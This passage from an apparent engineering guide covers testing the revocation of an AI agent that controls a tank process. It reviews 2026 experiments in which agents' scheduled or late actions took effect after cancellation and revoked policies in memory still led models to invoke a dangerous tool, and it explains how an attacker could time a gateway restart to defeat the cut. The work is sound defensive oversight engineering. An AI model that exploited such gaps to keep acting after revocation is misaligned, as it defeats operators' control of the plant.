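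The queue test has to run longer than the longest scheduled delay, because a five-minute test would miss a command due in ten minutes. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) found that an effect the agent had already scheduled still went through in two runs where they only cancelled the agent's task, and in a third where they withdrew its authority to start new work. The effect was blocked in the four runs that had a barrier at the receiving end, including one after a restart. For the tank, the equivalent barrier is a gateway placed after the queue.

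Late effects can also occur outside schedules. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found actions that took effect after a cancellation or timeout in widely used agent frameworks, the software that developers use to build agents. A message that the agent's run has ended is therefore not enough to pass the test.

The second-agent test should check that revocation blocks enough without blocking too much. Zhu and Wang include a case in which a shared worker loses the authority it got from one source but keeps working under authority from another. If the tank's two agents share a memory, the testers should also check it for anything the first agent left there. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested nine models whose memory still returned a revoked policy. With a guardrail on the tool, the models still invoked a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs. Filtering what the memory returned cut that to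 8.

On the night shift, the 30-second countdown could hide an operator's failure to act, so the test leader has to record whether a person gave the order. The leader should also choose a quiet hour and have someone ready to stop the test, because a surprise during a real fault elsewhere would be dangerous.

### Published experiments and exercises

Several experiments from 2026 measured parts of this chain.

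| Experiment | What the testers cut off | Result | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Optional Traps* | A client that had logged in to a decoy service | The gateway refused its valid token within 303 ms of the start of the login | One cloud machine |
| *Closing the Loop* | A sensor device under attack | The device was off the network 319 to 372 ms after the alert | Four trials |
| *Sovereign Execution Broker* | Certificates for cloud operations | 2.6 s on average, 5.2 s at worst | One polling interval |
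| Liu and colleagues | A live agent that worked on files and a database | Gateways refused all 31 later calls; with one link blocked, 344 calls got through and made 145 changes | Ten tasks, each run twice per condition |

The results suggest that a well-built gateway can refuse an agent within seconds, and sometimes in well under one second, but detection can take longer. The alarm in *Closing the Loop* needs three flagged one-minute windows, so at least two minutes pass before the response, which takes a third of a second. That delay exceeds the one minute that the tank's time budget allows for detection.

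None of the four had a physical process that needed a fallback, and Zhu and Wang leave physical effects out of their guarantee. Experiments with physical equipment, in turn, don't test revocation or isolation. *PLCBench* measures how much harm live AI agents can do, but not how fast anyone can remove them. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) tests the switch from a learned controller to trusted ones, first with equations, then in a detailed simulation and on a physical robot. The switching kept the robot safe when the researchers injected faults, but the task was following a path, and nobody had to revoke an identity or close a network.

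No published experiment appears to have tested the full sequence: ordering the cutoff of an AI agent that is controlling a process, measuring the agent's last effective command, and then having a conventional controller hold the process within limits. The equipment exists, since a rig like the one in *PLCBench* would need only a gateway, a standby controller and a clock added.

Large industry exercises are better evidence about people and plans. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, held GridEx VIII in November 2025. SecurityWeek reports nearly 50% more participants than in 2023, when over 250 organisations took part. The exercise tested participants' emergency plans against a scenario of cyber and physical threats. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC published its lessons on 2 March 2026, drawing on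 both the participants' play and a tabletop exercise for executives. Such an exercise can reveal that two companies each expect the other to act first, but GridEx wasn't designed to measure how quickly a gateway acts.

### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose the cut fails with probability p each time. The chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, if the tests are independent. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results, the 95% upper bound:

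p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. Thirty clean tests therefore still allow a failure rate of about 10%.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one live test a month | Time needed on the bench at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 2.5 years | 5 hours |
| 300 | About 1% | 25 years | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 250 years | 3 weeks |

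Live tests can't establish a low failure rate within a reasonable time, so the rate has to be estimated from bench tests. Live tests are used to confirm that the bench resembles the plant.

By the same rule, the 100 successful requests in *Optional Traps* are compatible with losing up to 3% of a legitimate client's requests. *Closing the Loop* has only four trials, so it needs the exact formula, which gives a bound of 53%. Khan puts the bound for no events in about 1,000 runs at roughly 0.4%, slightly above the simple rule's 0.3% because Khan's method is more cautious.

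Passing each of the tank's six tests 30 times gives 180 clean runs, which puts an upper bound of 3/180, or 1.7%, on the average failure rate across the six conditions. The bound for the queue test is still 3/30, or 10%, because only 30 of those runs test it.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the test runs are independent. Thirty cuts on one afternoon, with the same settings and operator, may amount to one test repeated 30 times. Liu and colleagues ran their main experiment in 60 blocks on two separate sets of machines and got identical counts in every block. They did not treat the blocks as 60 random samples, because the layout had predetermined the counts. A plant learns more from its runs if it varies the inflow, the level, the time of day and the moment of the order.

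### Faults that develop between tests

A cut that works today can be broken next month without anyone noticing. The contact behind the operator's button might corrode, for instance, and nothing in normal running would reveal it. Suppose such hidden faults appear at random at a rate λ, and the plant tests every T hours and repairs whatever it finds. Each interval brings λT faults on average, and each stays hidden for about half the interval. The fraction of time for which the cut doesn't work is therefore about

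λT/2

If λ is 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one fault in about 11 years, the cutoff is out of action 4.4% of the time with yearly tests (T = 8,760 hours) and 1.1% of the time with quarterly tests.

At the compromise rate and loss assumed earlier, a working cut saves about $175,000 a year on average. An unavailability of 4.4% reduces that saving by about $7,700, and 1.1% reduces it by about $1,900. The three extra tests a year together save about $5,800, so each is worth running if it costs less than about $1,900. A full handover would probably cost more than that, but a quick test with the test identity should cost less. A sensible schedule for the tank is therefore the quick test every quarter and the full chain once a year. If people could be hurt, more frequent full tests would be easy to justify.

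Neither formula covers a change in configuration, because both apply only if the system stays the same and failures occur at random. If a technician adds a firewall rule that opens a second route to the PLC, the cut will fail every time from then on, and 300 earlier successes are not evidence that it works in the new configuration.

An intelligent adversary also invalidates the assumption that failures happen by chance. Suppose the cut fails in only one situation out of 1,000, such as the 20 seconds while the gateway restarts. Randomly timed tests would almost always pass, but an attacker who knows about the restart can wait for it or cause it, and the cut then fails every time. Red teams are useful because they look for that situation instead of sampling at random.

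### Periodic proof tests and retests after changes

IEC 61511 requires plants to proof-test every safety instrumented system periodically, following a written procedure, to find faults that would stop it from working and that its diagnostics don't detect. The tests must cover the entire system, from the sensor through the logic to the valve or pump that acts, although a plant may test the parts at different intervals. The standard sets no fixed interval, so the plant derives one from its calculation of the average probability of failure on demand and reviews it as results accumulate. The simplest form of that calculation is λT/2, where λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and T is the test interval. The plant must also keep records of the tests and correct any faults they find.

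At the tank, these duties apply to the trip at 3.0 m. They don't automatically apply to the gateway or the level controller, which are part of the ordinary controls. It still makes sense to use the same method for them, because the plant relies on them so that the trip doesn't have to act.

Other rules set a schedule for testing but require less thorough tests. In the North American electricity industry, NERC's CIP-008 standard requires companies to test their incident response plans at least every 15 months, and CIP-003 every 36 months, according to Graham, the chief security officer of a power cooperative in North Dakota. Companies can meet both requirements with tabletop exercises, so a utility could comply for years without ever cutting off a real agent.

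Between scheduled tests, certain changes should trigger a retest. IEC 61511 takes this approach for safety systems: after a change to the application program, the plant repeats the full proof test unless a review justifies a partial one. A similar rule for the tank might look like this:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or model supplier | Cut latency, watchdog, count of needless cuts |
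| New permission, account or agent | Delegated rights, services lost by accident |
| Update to the gateway, firewall or identity service | Identity service down, queued commands, isolation of the zone |
| New PLC program or firmware | Every handover test on the bench, then one live handover |
| New valve or sensor, or a higher inflow | Valve travel, false reading, largest deviation |
| New crew or shift pattern | Night shift |

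In *Closing the Loop*, the login server received an updated list of revoked certificates but kept accepting a revoked one until a full restart; reloading its configuration wasn't enough. A test that checked only whether the list had arrived would have passed, so a retest after such an update should present the revoked certificate and check whether the server refuses it.

The first row of the table is the easiest to miss, because a supplier can update a hosted model without anyone at the plant doing anything. The contract should require notice of each new version, and the gateway can log the version with every command, so an unannounced change at least shows up the next morning.
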